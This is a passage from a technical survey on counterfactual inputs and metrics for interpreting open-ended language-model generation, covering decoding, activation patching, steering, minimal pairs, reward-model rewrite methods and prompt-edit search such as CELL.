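# Counterfactual inputs and metrics for evaluating open-ended text generation

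## What is a counterfactual for generated text?

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. Researchers use counterfactuals to look for the causes of a language model's output. They change one thing in the prompt or inside the model, then compare the new output with the old. One-word answers are easy to compare, but comparison is much harder in open-ended generation, where the model writes free text, such as an essay, a critique or a poem, and many different responses would be acceptable. Two essays differ in hundreds of places, and most of those differences may have nothing to do with the change.

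### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), their account of a browser tool that lets beginners experiment on the inside of a model. A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a position draw on the vectors at earlier positions but not later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the end of the text into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and these scores are called logits.

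Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. Suppose the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The probabilities are then .44, .33, .15 and .08. Only the gaps between logits matter here; adding 5 to all four would leave the probabilities where they were.

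A decoding method then picks a token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities by dividing every logit by the temperature before softmax is applied. Lowering it brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. The probability of "all" rises to .59 at temperature 0.5 and .95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, according to Jurafsky and Martin, which is why most systems sample.

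The software then appends the chosen token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. In the textbook example, the probability of "the" starts at .33 but rises to .77 once "all" is in place. Because everything the model has written becomes part of its input, small early differences grow, which causes most of the difficulty with long responses.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, illustrate this with a story that begins "Billy woke up in a". The story will be very different if the next word is "hotel" than if it is "spaceship". To measure the effect, they took a finished response from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each token, they swapped in the probable alternatives, had the model complete the text many times, and tallied the final answers. On one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common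 until the 34th token of the response, after which the completions converged on a wrong one, Mia Sara. Some of these abrupt shifts, or forks, occurred at unremarkable tokens such as spaces and punctuation marks. The experiments relied on outcomes that can be sorted into categories, so they don't measure how often a story or an essay forks, although the model generates those texts through the same loop, with each token fed back in.

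In practice, greedy decoding often doesn't remove the randomness, though in theory it should. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times through a large Qwen model at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The differences came from rounding. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and a different order rounds differently. When two tokens have nearly equal logits, that tiny error can change which one is chosen. When the researchers installed software that kept the order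 of additions fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. It is therefore worth running one prompt twice before comparing two under greedy decoding, to check whether its output changes.

### Verse and prose

*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) gives two prompts that differ in one word, "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?" The response to the first opens "Time is the unstoppable flow of events", and the response to the second opens "River without end, time flows silent through". Any reader can tell which response is prose and which is verse, but it is harder to say where in the response the difference is.

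For a factual prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the city of", the next token should be "Rome". If the prompt named the Eiffel Tower instead, it should be "Paris". We therefore only need to compare two known candidates at one position. Jurafsky and Martin show that other tasks can be put in this form too. For instance, to classify the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan", one can ask the model for the sentence's sentiment and check whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token.

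Verse is hard to measure that way. The two openings differ at their first token, "River" in the verse and "Time" in the other, but a poem about time may well begin with "Time", and an essay may begin with "River". The probability of "River" therefore measures how likely the model is to write this particular poem, or something else about rivers, rather than how likely it is to write verse. Later words don't help much either, since "time" and some form of "flow" appear in both openings. The second opening is verse because of its rhythm, its word order ("time flows silent") and presumably its later line breaks. These are relations among many tokens, and a researcher cannot specify their positions before the response exists.

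For narrower behaviours, a marker word can be good enough. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues mention earlier work that used the word "wedding" to detect when a model had turned to that subject, and the phrase "As an AI" to detect refusals. Even rhyme can be hard to isolate, although it depends on a single word at the end of a line. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy graduate students, one participant wanted to see how a rhyme forms inside a model. The participant's first prompt produced a more common word that didn't rhyme, and the contrast appeared only after the prompt was rewritten. The participant was using logit lens, which converts the activations at intermediate layers into tokens and works best when the continuation is a single predictable token.

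### Three questions that sound alike

"What would the model have written otherwise?" can mean at least three things.

A counterfactual for generated text can be a question about a changed prompt, such as what the model writes when the word "prose" becomes "verse". It can also be about a changed model, such as what the model writes for the prose prompt after someone has retrained it or altered its activations while it runs. Or it can be about one particular response. If the model has already written "Time is the unstoppable flow of events", the question is what *that response* would have been had the prompt called for verse.

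*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest is association, which covers what one can learn by observing. The next is intervention, which covers what happens if one acts, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. The highest is counterfactuals, which look back on something that has already happened, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Data from a lower level generally can't settle a question from a higher one. Even a perfect drug trial doesn't show whether aspirin stopped one patient's headache, because nobody can observe the same patient on the same day without the pill.

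In Pearl's notation, an association is $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ among cases where one observes $x$. An intervention is $P(y \mid do(x))$, the probability of $y$ when one sets $x$ oneself. Suppose one compares verse and prose responses from a log of real conversations. People who want verse probably ask about different subjects from people who want prose, so a difference between the responses might be due to the subjects. Running the two prompts about time avoids this, because one sets the form oneself and keeps the subject fixed. A counterfactual is $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that $y$ would have happened under $x$, given that the actual condition was $x'$ and the actual outcome was $y'$. Here $x$ is the verse prompt, $x'$ is the prose prompt, and $y'$ is the sentence about the unstoppable flow of events.

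On this scale, running a changed prompt and running a changed model are both interventions. Only the question about the particular response is a counterfactual in the strict sense. Researchers nonetheless call the verse prompt a counterfactual input, meaning a version of a prompt that differs in one chosen respect. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, object to this loose usage with good reason. An intervention yields new samples with no connection to the original response. If I sample once from the prose prompt and once from the verse prompt, some of the differences come from the word "verse" and some from random sampling, which would also make two samples from the prose prompt differ.

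A language model is easier to work with than a headache patient because the experimenter can restore the same weights and prompt exactly. Only the random draws that picked the tokens are missing. Ravfogel and colleagues infer draws that are consistent with the text and reuse them for the altered model. Ideal greedy decoding involves no random draws, so the distinction disappears, and the greedy response to the verse prompt is what the response would have been if that prompt had been used. However, greedy decoding shows only one possible text, and a different token at any point could have led to another.

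The question a researcher needs to ask depends on the claim they want to make. Many samples from each prompt can support a claim about the model's tendencies, such as "Asking for verse makes the model use more imagery." But no number of fresh samples can by itself establish a claim about one text, such as "This line is here because the prompt asked for verse."

### Changing the inside of the model

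Activation patching is the standard way to find which part of a model carries a difference between two prompts. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on the source prompt and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the target prompt, but overwrites the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one and lets the remaining layers run normally. In their demonstration, copying only the layer 20 activation for the token "Tower" makes the model complete the Colosseum prompt with "Paris".

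The result shows that this activation was sufficient, in this context, to produce the answer from the other prompt. If the output had stayed at "Rome", the relevant information would have had to be somewhere else. When the tool converts the layer-20 activation into tokens, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third, so the later layers still had to raise "Paris" to first place. Researchers repeat the procedure over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. They also usually want a finer measurement than whether the word changed. A common one is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome".

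Only the last step of this procedure changes for the verse example. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues give the model the prose prompt and patch one attention head (one of several units that compute attention within a layer) with its value from the verse prompt. There is no single word like "Paris" to look for, so they use the two responses the model gave earlier and measure how far the patch shifts probability from the whole prose response towards the whole verse response.

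Steering tries to control what the model writes. It usually starts with a set of paired prompts; Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use 50 pairs for each behaviour. Subtracting the average of an activation over all the prose prompts from its average over all the verse prompts gives a vector that is meant to point from prose towards verse. Adding this vector to the model's activations while the model handles a new prompt for prose should then push the response towards verse. A multiplier sets the strength. In their experiments, a larger multiplier increased success at first, but success then levelled off and fell.

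### What to change and what to measure

Every study of this kind has to choose what to change and what to measure, and a poor choice of either can ruin it.

A small change to a prompt can alter several things at once. To study refusal, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues pair "Instructions to plant a bomb" with "Instructions to plant a flower". The single word that differs changes both the subject and the danger. An attention head that only encodes the subject could make a response about bombs more probable, and because that response is a refusal, the head would appear to control refusal. To guard against this, they also test their steering on harmless prompts from a separate dataset, where a head that only encodes the subject of bombs should have little effect.

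Changes to the model have the same problem. Ravfogel and colleagues used a version of GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, that had been edited to place the Louvre in Rome. One of their original sentences says the Louvre was established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre. In the counterfactual version, the city is Rome, as intended, but the year is now 1108 and the founder is Pope Hadrian. We can't tell from the finished sentence alone whether the edit disturbed more than one fact, or whether it changed only the city and the word "Rome", once written, made a pope more likely.

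The probability of "River" is too narrow a measure because it misses most of what counts as verse, while a count of line breaks is too crude because it would give a high score to a shopping list. Asking a person, or a judge model (a language model that rates another model's responses), whether the text is in verse gets closer to the property of interest. But Sankaranarayanan and colleagues point out that such ratings are expensive, subjective, and hard to connect to particular activations. This is a large part of why researchers keep returning to probabilities, which a model can provide for any text with little computation.

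## How are minimal pairs of prompts or responses written?

A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the feature under study. For example, "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is ..." differ by the one word that sets the form. Few features can be changed this easily. No single word makes a film review more confident or a critique less polite, so researchers write the second text by hand, from a template, or with another language model, and then have to check that it differs only in the intended feature.

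### What makes a good pair

The two texts in a minimal pair should differ in only one feature, but changing one feature can also change another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that look for mechanisms inside language models, includes some very easy multiple-choice questions. One begins "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?" and offers four colours labelled A to D. One variant changes the noun, so that a banana is pink, and another changes the colour, so that salmon meat is yellow. Each variant also turns a true statement into a false one. Llama-3.1 8B answers 92% of the original questions correctly, but only 70% with a new noun and 72% with a new colour. When both change, the statement is true again (a banana is yellow), and accuracy is 96%. The test set has only 50 questions, and two smaller models show little or no drop. Still, the most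 likely explanation for Llama's pattern is that the truth of the statement affected accuracy more than the change of noun or colour did.

Both texts should also be natural, meaning that the model could plausibly encounter them in ordinary use. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to reverse the sentiment of various texts. One was an assistant's question about whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square, which has no sentiment to reverse. After two rewrites, the options were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". If a model reacts badly to that sentence, we can't tell whether the cause is the negativity or the oddness.

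Activation patching also requires the token positions in the two prompts to line up. Suppose the first prompt contains "Mary gave an apple" and the second replaces "Mary" with a name that splits into three tokens instead of one. Every later word in the second prompt then sits two positions further along, so copying activations position by position from the second prompt into the first puts the activation for "gave" where "apple" should be. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by using only names that are a single token in every model they test. They also let researchers pick positions by role, such as the token of the correct answer, wherever it falls. Alignment doesn't matter if one only compares the two outputs.

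Finally, the model's behaviour has to differ between the two texts. Changing salmon to a banana leaves D as the right answer, so there is no change of answer for a patch to transfer. A pair can also fail, less obviously, when the right answer changes but the model gets it wrong. Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small open model, answers every original colour question correctly, but only 52% once arbitrary letters such as E, Z, F and L replace A to D. In about half of those pairs, patching would transfer a wrong answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore drop, in one part of the benchmark, every example where the model errs on either prompt. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a competition built on the same benchmark, kept only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. Qwen exceeds that threshold on the original questions, so the variants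 need to be checked too. Open-ended prompts take more work to check, because a request for a slightly warmer essay may produce the same sort of essay as before, and one has to read or classify several responses to find out.

### Noise or a matched word

Some early patching studies added random noise to the vectors of the first prompt's key tokens instead of writing a second prompt. They then patched the undamaged activations back in. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this with swapping the key tokens for matched ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". The noise in this comparison had a spread three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors.

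In one experiment, GPT-2 XL completed factual prompts from a set of 145 matched pairs. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, as in earlier work that used noise, but with the swap the peak was hardly noticeable. The noise peak was two to five times as high as the swap peak, depending on how many layers they patched together. Zhang and Nanda don't call the noise result an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks with another model the swap gave the sharper peak. But in the GPT-2 XL experiment, a researcher's conclusion about where the model stores facts would have depended on which method they used.

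A second experiment helps explain why the methods disagree, because other researchers had already worked out much of the mechanism involved. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". A few of its attention heads attend to the right name and copy it. On intact prompts, these heads place an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John", and the heads work as before with the names exchanged. If the second "John" gets noise instead, the heads divide their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. The noise therefore removed the information about who gave the book and also disrupted the mechanism that uses it.

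The researchers then restored a group of earlier heads whose output largely determines where the copying heads attend. This fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after the swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) and about half of it after noise (0.49).

Zhang and Nanda explain that noise creates inputs unlike anything in the model's training, so a component may look important or unimportant because the noise disrupted the model. Swapping a word avoids this because the prompt is still an ordinary sentence. They recommend swapping whenever possible and using noise only when no comparable word exists or the tokens won't align. They call their evidence tentative, and their largest model had 6 billion parameters, but their argument doesn't seem to depend on model size.

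However, a matched pair reveals only the processing that depends on the difference between its members. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so any activation that represents "landmark" or "Europe" will be much the same in both prompts, and patching it will do nothing. Similarly, Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three copying heads when they altered the second "John", but nearly every variant of the method found all three when they instead altered the two names in the opening clause.

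### The second prompt defines the task

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. One of their prompts puts Nick and John at a car dealership and ends with "Nick offered a nail to", which should continue with "John". If the second prompt replaces Nick and John with Max and Fred, patching finds whatever makes the model rank John above a name from outside the sentence, and part of that is that the sentence mentions John. If the second prompt instead keeps both names but has John offer the nail, the prompts differ only in which of the two is the giver. Two teams using different second prompts could therefore report different mechanisms for what they both call the same task, and both be right. The benchmark fixes the second prompts for each example so that every method is tested on the same question.

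The multiple-choice tasks show how a hypothesis can guide the choice of a second prompt. Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that a model first finds the right answer's position in the list, then looks up the letter at that position. In the original question about salmon, pink is fourth and is labelled D. The fourth option is always labelled D in ordinary questions, so no number of them can separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter.

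If one copies an activation from a second prompt into the original, the output depends on what the activation carries. If it carries the letter, the model should give the second prompt's answer. If it carries the position, the model should give whichever letter the *original* has at that position. If it carries neither, the answer stays D. The table lists the predicted answers for three different second prompts.

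| Change in the second prompt | Its right answer | Output if the activation carries the position | Output if it carries the letter | Output if it carries neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order: pink moves to third place | C | C | C | D |
| Letters: E, Z, F, L replace A, B, C, D | L | D | L | D |
| Both | F | C | F | D |

Changing only the order doesn't separate the effect of position from that of the letter. Changing only the letters isolates the letter's effect, but an activation that encodes position then gives the same result as one that has no effect. The hypotheses predict different results only when both the order and the letters change. The rule that one feature should change is meant to keep explanations distinguishable, and changing two features serves that purpose here.

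The results supported the hypothesis fairly well. The researchers trained a method to find the part of an activation that carries each variable, using easy school science questions in the same format. In the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, swapping the part that carries position produced the predicted letter in 84% of cases, and swapping the part that carries the answer letter did so in 99%. Copying entire activations also worked in some layers but did poorly on average, because an entire activation can carry both variables at once.

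The same design would be useful for essays. "Write as a lawyer" and "Write as a pirate" call for different vocabulary, formality and probably subject matter, and further prompts could combine these features in other ways. But nobody can fill in the table of predictions, because a hypothesis about formality predicts a vast range of acceptable essays rather than the one letter predicted by each hypothesis about the salmon question.

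### Rewriting a finished response

One way around this is to build the pair from responses. The researcher takes a finished text, changes a single attribute, and scores both versions. The score might come from a classifier or from the probability that the language model itself assigns to each version. Much recent work uses reward models, which score responses to a prompt and stand in for human preferences in training.

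The practice began with text classifiers. Contrast sets are test examples that people have edited slightly so that the correct label changes, and counterfactually augmented data adds similarly edited examples to the training set. Polyjuice used a GPT-2 model trained to generate varied edits, while MiCE searched for a small edit that would change a particular classifier's prediction.

Researchers now mostly ask a large model to do the rewriting. For sentiment, Reber and colleagues tell it to make the response positive or negative "but change *nothing* else". *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a more elaborate prompt, which asks the model to find the elements of a response that raise or lower the attribute, alter them, and then check that the attribute has improved. Such instructions usually take a few attempts to get right. When a response was phrased as a question, GPT-4o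 often answered it instead of rewriting it, until Reber and colleagues told it not to.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, use guided edits to explain why a reward model scores one response above another. For each of 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words and edits around them to make the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. In one example, a user asks for advice about a school exam. A vaguer version of the preferred response scored lower than the original but still above the rejected response, while a version that encouraged cheating scored below it. Jiang and colleagues call only the second version a counterfactual, because it flips the preference. They call the first a semifactual, because the preference holds even if the response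 is vaguer. They measure the reward model's sensitivity to an attribute by the share of comparisons in which editing for that attribute flips the preference.

The researchers use two metrics to measure how much of a response survives an edit. One is word-level edit distance, the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. The other is the distance between vectors that represent the texts' meanings. On a dataset about harmful requests, this second distance averaged 0.36 for guided edits and about 0.70 for both Polyjuice and unguided GPT-4o edits. Guided edits also flipped the preference from both sides in 69% of comparisons on that dataset and 80% on a dataset about helpfulness. With responses of around 800 words, the rate fell to 33%. One focused edit may have less effect in a long text, but the researchers had also selected those pairs for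 a clear gap in quality, and a wide gap is harder to close at any length. A flip rate always depends on both how strongly an attribute affects the preference and how close the original comparison was.

The edits revealed some odd preferences. One reward model rightly preferred a response that avoided helping a user bet on dog fights, but it scored that response even higher after an edit made the response disrespectful to the user. This would be hard to notice from the original pair of responses.

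A weakness of preset attribute lists is that the attributes overlap. An edit that makes a response less helpful will usually make it less informative too. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, consider such lists too coarse and train a model to propose concrete behaviours. They test each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one, and count it as a success only if the first score rises and the second falls. For one reward model, training a small explainer on the outcomes of these tests raised its success rate from 32% to 48%, but most of its explanations still failed.

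The two-way test partly protects against clumsy rewriting. If the rewriter tidies every text it edits, the tidying will raise the score in both directions, so the removal half of the test will tend to fail. But some side effects reverse along with the edit. Adding examples makes a response longer and removing them makes it shorter, so a reward model that only rewards length could appear to reward examples.

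Rewrites can also hold the content fixed and change the style. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralises formatting, verbosity or tone in the preferred response, then measures how much its lead over the rejected response changes and whether the lead disappears. A large change is a bad sign, because the content is supposed to stay the same. A sensitivity of zero is ambiguous, because the method records it both for perfectly stable preferences and for examples with no valid rewrite.

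### Reversing sentiment with few edits

*How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) studies how models turn a positive text into a negative one, or the reverse, with as few changes as possible. Its basic prompt is "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is", and it compares the logits of "bad" and "good" as the next token. In GPT-2, one attention head passes on the label "Negative" and makes "bad" more likely, while another passes on "good" and makes the model more likely to repeat it.

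However, there is more than one minimal way to reverse a sentiment. If the prompt ends "This movie is not", the right continuation is "good", and the heads largely exchange roles, so the one that obstructed the reversal now helps it. The claim that a certain head "preserves sentiment" is therefore true for reversal by antonym but misleading for reversal by negation. Mueller and colleagues make the same point about defining the task in another setting.

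Nguyen and colleagues then had GPT-2 rewrite whole sentences from real film reviews with the sentiment reversed, while amplifying the attention head that carries the label. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of outputs that a sentiment classifier labels differently from the original. To measure how much of the original was preserved, they counted the token edits between it and the output. Amplification raised the flip rate from under 50% to over 90%, while the edit distance changed by less than 10%. They could not also suppress the head that repeats the original word, because real sentences vary in length and the position of that word is unknown in advance.

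Reporting the two measures together makes sense because either is easy to satisfy alone. Copying the input gives perfect preservation, and writing "Terrible." for every input flips every positive review. Even together, the measures don't show that the edits were few, because the 10% is relative to GPT-2's own unamplified output and shows only that the edits didn't grow much. Edit distance also ignores meaning. "This salad is bad" and "That movie is bad" are both two edits away from "This movie is good", but only the second is still about the movie.

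### Correcting the rewriter's side effects

When a model rewrites a response to change one attribute, it usually changes something else too. In one response from Reber and colleagues' data, the assistant said it didn't understand the term "task rabbit" and asked for clarification. When GPT-4o was asked to make the response's sentiment positive, it wrote "Certainly!" and explained what Task Rabbit is. The reward increased, but we can't attribute the increase to sentiment because the rewrite also replaced a request for clarification with an answer.

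Reading the rewrites shows whether the intended attribute changed, but it is much less reliable for detecting small, systematic changes that nobody is looking for. Reber and colleagues therefore have the model rewrite each text a second time, back to its original sentiment. If the first rewrite had changed only the sentiment, the second should have restored the original spread of rewards, but in their data it did not.

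Their correction, RATE, uses this second rewrite in place of the original. Let $R(y)$ be the reward for response $y$, and let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of it that has the attribute if $w = 1$ and lacks it if $w = 0$. For a response that starts with the attribute, the obvious estimate of the attribute's effect is

$$R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0))$$

and the corrected estimate is

$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0)).$$

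Both texts in the second formula have been through the rewriter, so its habits should affect both.

To test this, the researchers needed an attribute with a known effect. They chose whether a film review begins with a vowel, which shouldn't affect a reward model's score, and added typos to the reviews that did. A review starting "It wsa great to see smoe" scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite began with "Great", fixed the spelling without being asked, and scored −5.6. The second rewrite went back to "It was great", still without typos, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives the estimate that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

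The proof that this works rests on two assumptions. Call the features that the rewriter never touches $z$ (the topic, say) and the features it may disturb $\xi$ (spelling, layout). The first assumption is that the disturbed features come out with the same distribution whichever way the rewrite goes. The second is that the reward is a sum, with one part for the attribute and the untouched features and another for the disturbed ones:

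$$R = R_{W,Z}(w, z) + R_\xi(\xi).$$

Then $R_\xi$ has the same average for the first and second rewrites, so this average cancels when we subtract, leaving $R_{W,Z}(1, z) - R_{W,Z}(0, z)$, the effect of the attribute alone.

The second assumption fails if, for example, a reward model penalizes typos more in a formal letter than in a casual one. If the rewriter always removes typos, the estimate for formality will apply to text without typos, which may not match the original. The first assumption is more worrying. A request for more helpfulness tends to add material and a request for less tends to remove it, so length changes with the direction of the rewrite and doesn't cancel out. He and colleagues' two-way test has the same gap.

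Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, use a related idea in training. They train an encoder to recognise attributes such as length and confidence inside a reward model, partly from controlled rewrites, and add a separate term to capture changes common to all the rewrites. This term should capture a general change such as fixing typos, but would presumably miss a side effect specific to one attribute.

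Across several leading reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than simply comparing responses with and without each attribute. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long responses may be mainly an artefact of such simple comparisons. That probably isn't true of reward models in general. When Liu and colleagues edited a different reward model to depend less on superficial attributes, including length, language models trained with it became less wordy, which would be surprising if its length bias had been only an artefact.

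Double rewriting also doesn't help when an attribute doesn't fit the text. In one dataset, a response that called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup was labeled "negative". The positive rewrite barely changed it, and the reward went from 0.100 to 0.102. The rewrite back to "negative" called the soup a disappointing example and scored 0.051. The single-rewrite estimate is close to zero and the double-rewrite estimate is large because the second rewrite is negative and the original wasn't. Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and they acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective.

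The problem would be worse with verse. A model that turns prose into verse will probably add rarer words and more imagery, then remove them when it turns the verse back into prose, so double rewriting would count them as effects of verse. The researcher has to decide when writing the instruction whether they are side effects or part of what we mean by verse. For example, "Add line breaks and metre but keep the vocabulary" specifies a different counterfactual from "turn this into a poem".

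## How can a search find the prompt edit that changes a response?

To write a minimal pair, a researcher has to guess which feature of the prompt matters, which is often not obvious. If a model gives an evasive answer, or writes a grim story from a comic premise, any word in a fifty-word prompt could be responsible. In such cases, a program can try many edits, run the model on each edited prompt, and report one that changes the response.

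*CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) describes a search for prompt edits that change a response. Given a prompt about right-wing conservatism, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replied that political trends are complex. When the search changed the prompt to ask about conservatism in general, the model gave the opposite answer. In another example, the model gave an informative answer about its job only when asked for the most important part instead of the worst. The researchers offer such edits as explanations. By this account, the model wrote what it did because it would have written something contradictory if the prompt had been slightly different.

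### A score in place of a label

Earlier searches of this kind, such as MiCE, explained classifiers, so an edit succeeded if it changed the label. A text generator has no label, and almost any edit will change its text. Replacing "film" with "movie" may produce a response with dozens of different words and exactly the same opinion. The user therefore has to specify which differences count, and Luss and colleagues do this with a scoring function. Their problem is

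$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\big(x_0, \text{LLM}(x_0), \text{LLM}(x)\big) \ge \delta$$

where $x_0$ is the original prompt, $x$ is an edited prompt, and $\text{LLM}(x)$ is the model's response to $x$. The function $f$ measures the distance between the prompts, here as the number of replacements, and $g$ scores how the new response differs from the original one. The aim is to find the closest prompt whose score reaches the threshold $\delta$.

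The score needs the original response because a sentence such as "No, it rarely works" contradicts some responses and agrees with others. It may also need the original prompt, because an answer's quality depends on the question.

Luss and colleagues define three scores. The contradiction score is $p_2 - p_1$, where $p_2$ is the probability that the new response contradicts the original and $p_1$ is the probability that the original contradicts itself, which should be close to zero. Both probabilities come from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The preference score is the difference between the two probabilities from a model trained to predict which of two responses is more helpful for a given prompt.

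The last score, intended for summaries, uses BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many words and short phrases two texts share. If $a$ is the BLEU between the two prompts and $b$ the BLEU between the two responses, the score is $0.2a + 0.8(1 - b)$. For example, if $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.3, the score is 0.74. This score is the crudest of the three, since a summary that says the same thing in other words also gets a high score.

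A judge model can also supply the score. In a demonstration, Luss and colleagues had a language model rate replies for qualities such as helpfulness, then searched for edits to the assistant's earlier turns that changed the rating. In one conversation, a user reported that a roommate was self-harming, and an edit to the assistant's previous turn made its next reply less urgent.

### Mask, infill, generate and score

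The program splits the prompt into pieces of one, two or three words. It replaces a piece with a blank, and a smaller language model (T5-large in the experiments) fills the blank with something plausible, which keeps the edited prompt reasonably natural. The model under study responds to the edited prompt, and the scoring function compares that response with the original response. If the score reaches the threshold, the search stops.

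The greedy version, m-CELL, tries editing each piece once. If no edit succeeds, it keeps the edit with the highest score and repeats on the remaining pieces. With $n$ pieces, this can take $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = n(n+1)/2$ calls to the model. That is 210 calls for a prompt of 20 single-word pieces and 125,250 for a document of 500.

The main version, CELL, works within a limit on the number of calls. It starts from several edited prompts, some made directly from the original and others by editing prompts it has already tried. It samples a few variations around each, keeps the most promising ones, and then uses more calls on each of those. If it reaches the limit, it returns the best edit it has found. In a test on news articles, the number of calls levelled off as the articles got longer. The greedy version scaled so badly that the researchers had to stop it after two minutes.

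Both versions can find only edits that the infilling model proposes. If replacing "conservatism" with one word doesn't change the answer, a different replacement might still reverse it.

### How often the search succeeds

Luss and colleagues tested CELL on 500 prompts from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a dataset for studying ethics in dialogue. As a baseline, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to edit each prompt as little as possible so that the new response would contradict the old one. Across seven temperatures, an NLI classifier found contradictions for 75 to 85% of CELL's prompts, against 12 to 15% of the baseline's. A judge model also found CELL's prompts closer in meaning to the originals more often than the baseline's, although the margin was small at some temperatures (51% to 48% at its narrowest).

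The gap in contradictions is large, but the baseline had only one attempt per prompt and no feedback, while CELL tried many edits and checked each one. A fairer comparison would let the language model propose as many edits as CELL tries and keep the best.

Unlike the baseline, CELL also used an NLI model, nli-deberta-v3-base, to guide its search. Luss and colleagues name no second NLI model for the evaluation, so the same one was most likely used to count successes. If so, any response that the model wrongly classed as a contradiction would help CELL in both the search and the evaluation, while the baseline could not use such mistakes to guide its search.

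The researchers also report the flip rate, here the share of prompts for which the search finds an edit that passes the threshold. For CELL with the contradiction score, it was 58 to 71% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 66 to 79% on the 70-billion-parameter one, depending on the size of the pieces. With the preference score, it was 88 to 95%. With the contradiction score, the edit distance averaged 19% of the prompt's length when the pieces were single words and 32% when they were three words long, or about four to six changed words in a 20-word prompt. The greedy version generally made slightly smaller edits but succeeded less often.

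### Is the edit minimal, and does it explain anything?

The formal problem is to find the smallest edit that works, but neither algorithm is guaranteed to find it. The greedy version keeps the best edit from each round even if a later edit makes it unnecessary. It can also miss a pair of words that matter only together, because neither looks promising alone.

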